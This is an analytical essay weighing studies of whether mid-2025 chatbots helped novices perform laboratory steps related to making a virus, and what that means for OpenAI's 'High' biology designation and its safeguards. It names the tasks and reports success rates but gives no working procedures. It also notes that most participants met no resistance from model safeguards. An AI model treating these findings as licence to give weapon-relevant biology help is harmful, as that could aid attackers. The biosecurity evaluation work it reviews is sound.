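When OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent "High" for biology in July 2025, researchers had barely tested in real laboratories whether novices could do the work with a chatbot's advice. The largest experiment on the question was under way in Massachusetts, but its results came out in February 2026.

### The laboratory trial of summer 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they fit OpenAI's definition of a novice reasonably well. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers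 blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search engines, which made its conditions close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The five tasks used low-risk materials and represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three counted as core tasks because someone who failed any one of them could not make a virus. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

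The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Success with AI and internet | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
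| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI helped most with growing cells, though the gap between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The gap was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps across the last four tasks, and the AI group did better on all of them except the final step of assembling DNA.

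Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a lower success rate with AI, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%.

When the trial began, the strongest OpenAI model available was o3, and OpenAI had not treated any of the available models as High. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, for the last 12 sessions, and the paper does not list ChatGPT agent among the models. GPT-5's late arrival matters less than it seems, because o3 had scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. ChatGPT agent's clearest advantage was in searching the literature, and the trial can't show whether that would have helped anyone with lab work. Claude Opus 4, which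 Anthropic had put under ASL-3, was available throughout. The companies' safety classifiers were off.

### What the result can rule out

When a trial finds no significant difference, AI may have made no difference or the trial may have been too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned their trial around a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. Experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had expected a rise from 12% to 27%. In both cases, AI would have slightly more than doubled the success rate.

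The AI group did slightly worse, with an observed ratio of 0.79 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't exclude a doubling, which is the effect the researchers designed it to find. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time, compared with about 73% for a tripling.

The result looks stronger in percentage points. The interval for the difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from about −10 to +7 points, far below the 15 or 22 points people had expected. The two calculations differ so much because hardly anyone succeeded in either group, and doubling a starting rate of under 7% adds only a few points.

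People who doubt the danger can reasonably cite the difference in percentage points, since AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists. The ratio of success rates matters more for estimating the risk of an attack. If a small number of people try each year and few succeed, doubling their chances roughly doubles the expected harm. The trial's results do count against very large effects. In the companion forecasting study by Parry and colleagues, the hypothetical result that made forecasters more worried was a fivefold improvement, which lies well outside the trial's interval.

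Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the steps into one continuous project, and the researchers simplified some tasks, particularly assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

One finding challenges the view that the need for laboratory skill is the main protection. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although the researchers had expected this task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Five novices completed the whole core sequence this way in eight weeks, though they had a good laboratory and worked with a harmless virus.

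The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio (a pandemic-prevention nonprofit) and the Packard Foundation funded the trial. They commented on the design but had no authority over it, and Hong and colleagues registered their main analysis before they learned who had been in which group. Kathleen Vogel, one of the sceptics discussed earlier, sat on the advisory board.

### Two laboratory pilots

The other laboratory studies are much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT running o1 plus the internet, and the other five had only the internet. The task was a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

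On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which blurred the comparison. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot, and argue that such studies should focus on observing how AI helps people, because large enough samples will be rare.

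An early version of the study used ChatGPT with vision and voice, which kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Using o1 in the final version seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no sign that Claude helped. All of them did surprisingly well on the basic procedures, including those who had only the internet, so Claude had little room to improve their results. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many think. A pilot with eight people doing easy tasks can't show much either way, but the internet group in the larger trial also grew cells better than expected.

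### Planning and knowledge tests

Researchers have far more evidence about work done at a desk, where early studies found no significant benefit from language models. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy over the internet. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

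Anthropic's 2025 planning trial was the first prominent experiment to find clear evidence that AI helped. Anthropic contrasted it with a 2023 experiment of similar design that had found no significant difference, and attributed the change to better models. The trial's main weakness is that participants did not have to carry out their plans.

In the largest desk study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity. Ten novices without a scientific background answered six sets of written questions, alternating between using AI and only the internet. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each usually did one long computer task with or without AI. The models included o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through.

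Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. The share of right answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. That is still a large effect, and the interval is well above 1.

The gain was even larger on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of SecureBio questions about failed laboratory experiments. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while expert virologists had scored 22.2%. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their score doesn't show what they could do with the same tools. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

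AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is poor evidence. It does fit with ChatGPT agent's advantage in finding the right paper.

The study's main weakness is that only ten people took the written tests, and asking each of them more questions doesn't make the sample larger. The participants also knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the published questions online.

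The models do even better without a human partner. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the best models of spring 2026 scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

UK AISI's findings are also mostly about what models can write. Hindustan Times says the institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably produce laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. Hong and colleagues cite the same report as one of the few hands-on studies before theirs, all of them very small or short.

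### Why desk and laboratory results diverge

Part of a model's ability is lost when novices use it, even before they attempt any lab work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 alone scored about 44%, while novices with AI scored 28%. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the people using them. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a bad answer.

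When participants in the laboratory trial had to choose materials for assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group sent in its first requests sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

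In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which re-examined the participants' conversations. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

If novices failed mainly because the models misled them, better models will help them more and the trial's result will soon be out of date, but if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better advice will change much less. The reanalysis supports the first explanation for assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right materials. But it shows only that newer models give better advice, not that novices who follow it succeed in the laboratory.

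Manual skill and visual information also mattered. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. More practice with AI might not have helped, since the people who used it most, or uploaded the most images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

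The scoring also differs, since a written test gives credit for each right answer, while the trial's main measure required success at three difficult tasks in a row. People without AI had almost no chance on expert-level exam questions, but they were in a much better position in the laboratory, where they had eight weeks to watch videos, make mistakes and try again.

### Why trials arrive late

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the laboratory trial, has written that it took four people over a year and cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million, and researchers can run it on a new model straight away. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial's participants were still in the laboratory.

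By the time the results appeared, OpenAI and its competitors had moved on to newer models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, OpenAI was testing whether GPT-6.2 could predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments and run much of a simulated laboratory workflow. A 2025 trial of novices who asked chatbots for advice provides little evidence about a model like that.

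The delay matters less for judging OpenAI's 2025 decision, because the trial tested models of the same generation during the same summer. Although the trial couldn't inform that decision, it is about as direct a test of it as anyone could have designed.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside quick written tests for each new model. A company would release a model after the quick tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial found a serious effect. He accepts that this assumes a few months of higher risk are tolerable, and that it works only if the company can reverse its decision, so it would not suit models with public weights. In 2025 OpenAI was more cautious, since it applied the High safeguards from the day of launch.

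More money for such work may be coming. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its aims is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### How people have read the results

The laboratory trial gave the doubters the most support. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the plain-language account from the nonprofit that ran it, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". Righetti wrote that the result suggests current AI poses less risk than most experts had inferred from the written tests. The forecasters in the companion study also lowered their estimates. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, made the doubters'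 general point to Hindustan Times, saying that producing a deadly virus is harder than having its genetic material.

None of the trial's authors took it as an argument against safeguards. Righetti argued that companies should build them before a trial shows an urgent need, because classifiers take months to develop and they improve with use. He distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when it must have them working reliably. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5, that it wanted to be ready for later models, is a good reason to start developing safeguards early, but it doesn't show that they already had to be in place for GPT-5.

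Other researchers drew more alarming conclusions from the desk studies. Zhang and colleagues argued that governments and developers must either show that released models don't make dangerous biology easier or put much stronger protections on them. They pointed out that about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence about safeguards, because the researchers inferred it from what participants wrote, and many of the questions were ones that a model might legitimately answer. It also doesn't test OpenAI's High protections, because OpenAI did not treat the study's main OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, as High.

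In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, with four colleagues, dispute the doubters' strongest argument. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity specialists shouldn't rely on people's inexperience to keep the public safe. The success of novices who used the internet to learn to grow cells partly supports this. But only about 6% of the trial's participants completed the core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided, so inexperience still stopped most of them.

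*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two February studies the most rigorous attempts yet to ground this debate in evidence. The studies' results are compatible. Mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' ability to answer questions at a desk, but improved similar novices' laboratory performance modestly or not at all.

### The 2025 decision in hindsight

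OpenAI's decision looks reasonable given what people knew in the summer of 2025. Its models were outscoring specialists on written tests, and Anthropic had just found that a comparable model helped people write better plans. Nobody had good laboratory evidence, but the experts who made predictions about the trial thought AI would more than double novices' success, so they would have told OpenAI that a substantial effect was likely if it had asked. The null results OpenAI could have cited against such an effect came from older models, or from its own one-hour quiz with a version of the agent that still refused requests.

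The later evidence suggests that the models were not in fact High, but it can't settle the matter, partly because OpenAI has never attached a number to "meaningful" assistance. The trial's power figures give a rough idea of how far its result should move someone's opinion. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a person thought there was a 20% chance that the models had reached High, and then learned only that the main result was not significant. That would happen about 95% of the time if AI had no effect.

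| What "High" would mean in the trial | Chance of missing such an effect | Probability of High after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the odds of success | 64% | about 14% |
| AI triples the odds of success | 27% | about 7% |

With the illustrative costs used earlier, the safeguards were worth having at any probability above about 8%. They would therefore still be worth having if doubling the odds counts as High, but would fall just short if High requires tripling them. The calculation leaves out the signs of modest benefit on individual tasks, which would raise the probabilities, and the AI group's slightly worse overall performance, which would lower them.

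The paper also covers only laboratory work. Anthropic found a large gain in planning, which could support the High designations, but OpenAI's definition concerns help in creating a threat, and a better plan is of limited use to someone who can't carry it out. ChatGPT agent remains the least certain case because the paper does not list it among the models that participants used.

These results don't show that OpenAI's newer models are safe, because those models give better advice and score well above o3 on the same virology test. OpenAI has said that laboratory studies might change its conclusion about GPT-5.6. A trial of that model with novices in a real laboratory would be the most useful evidence it could get.
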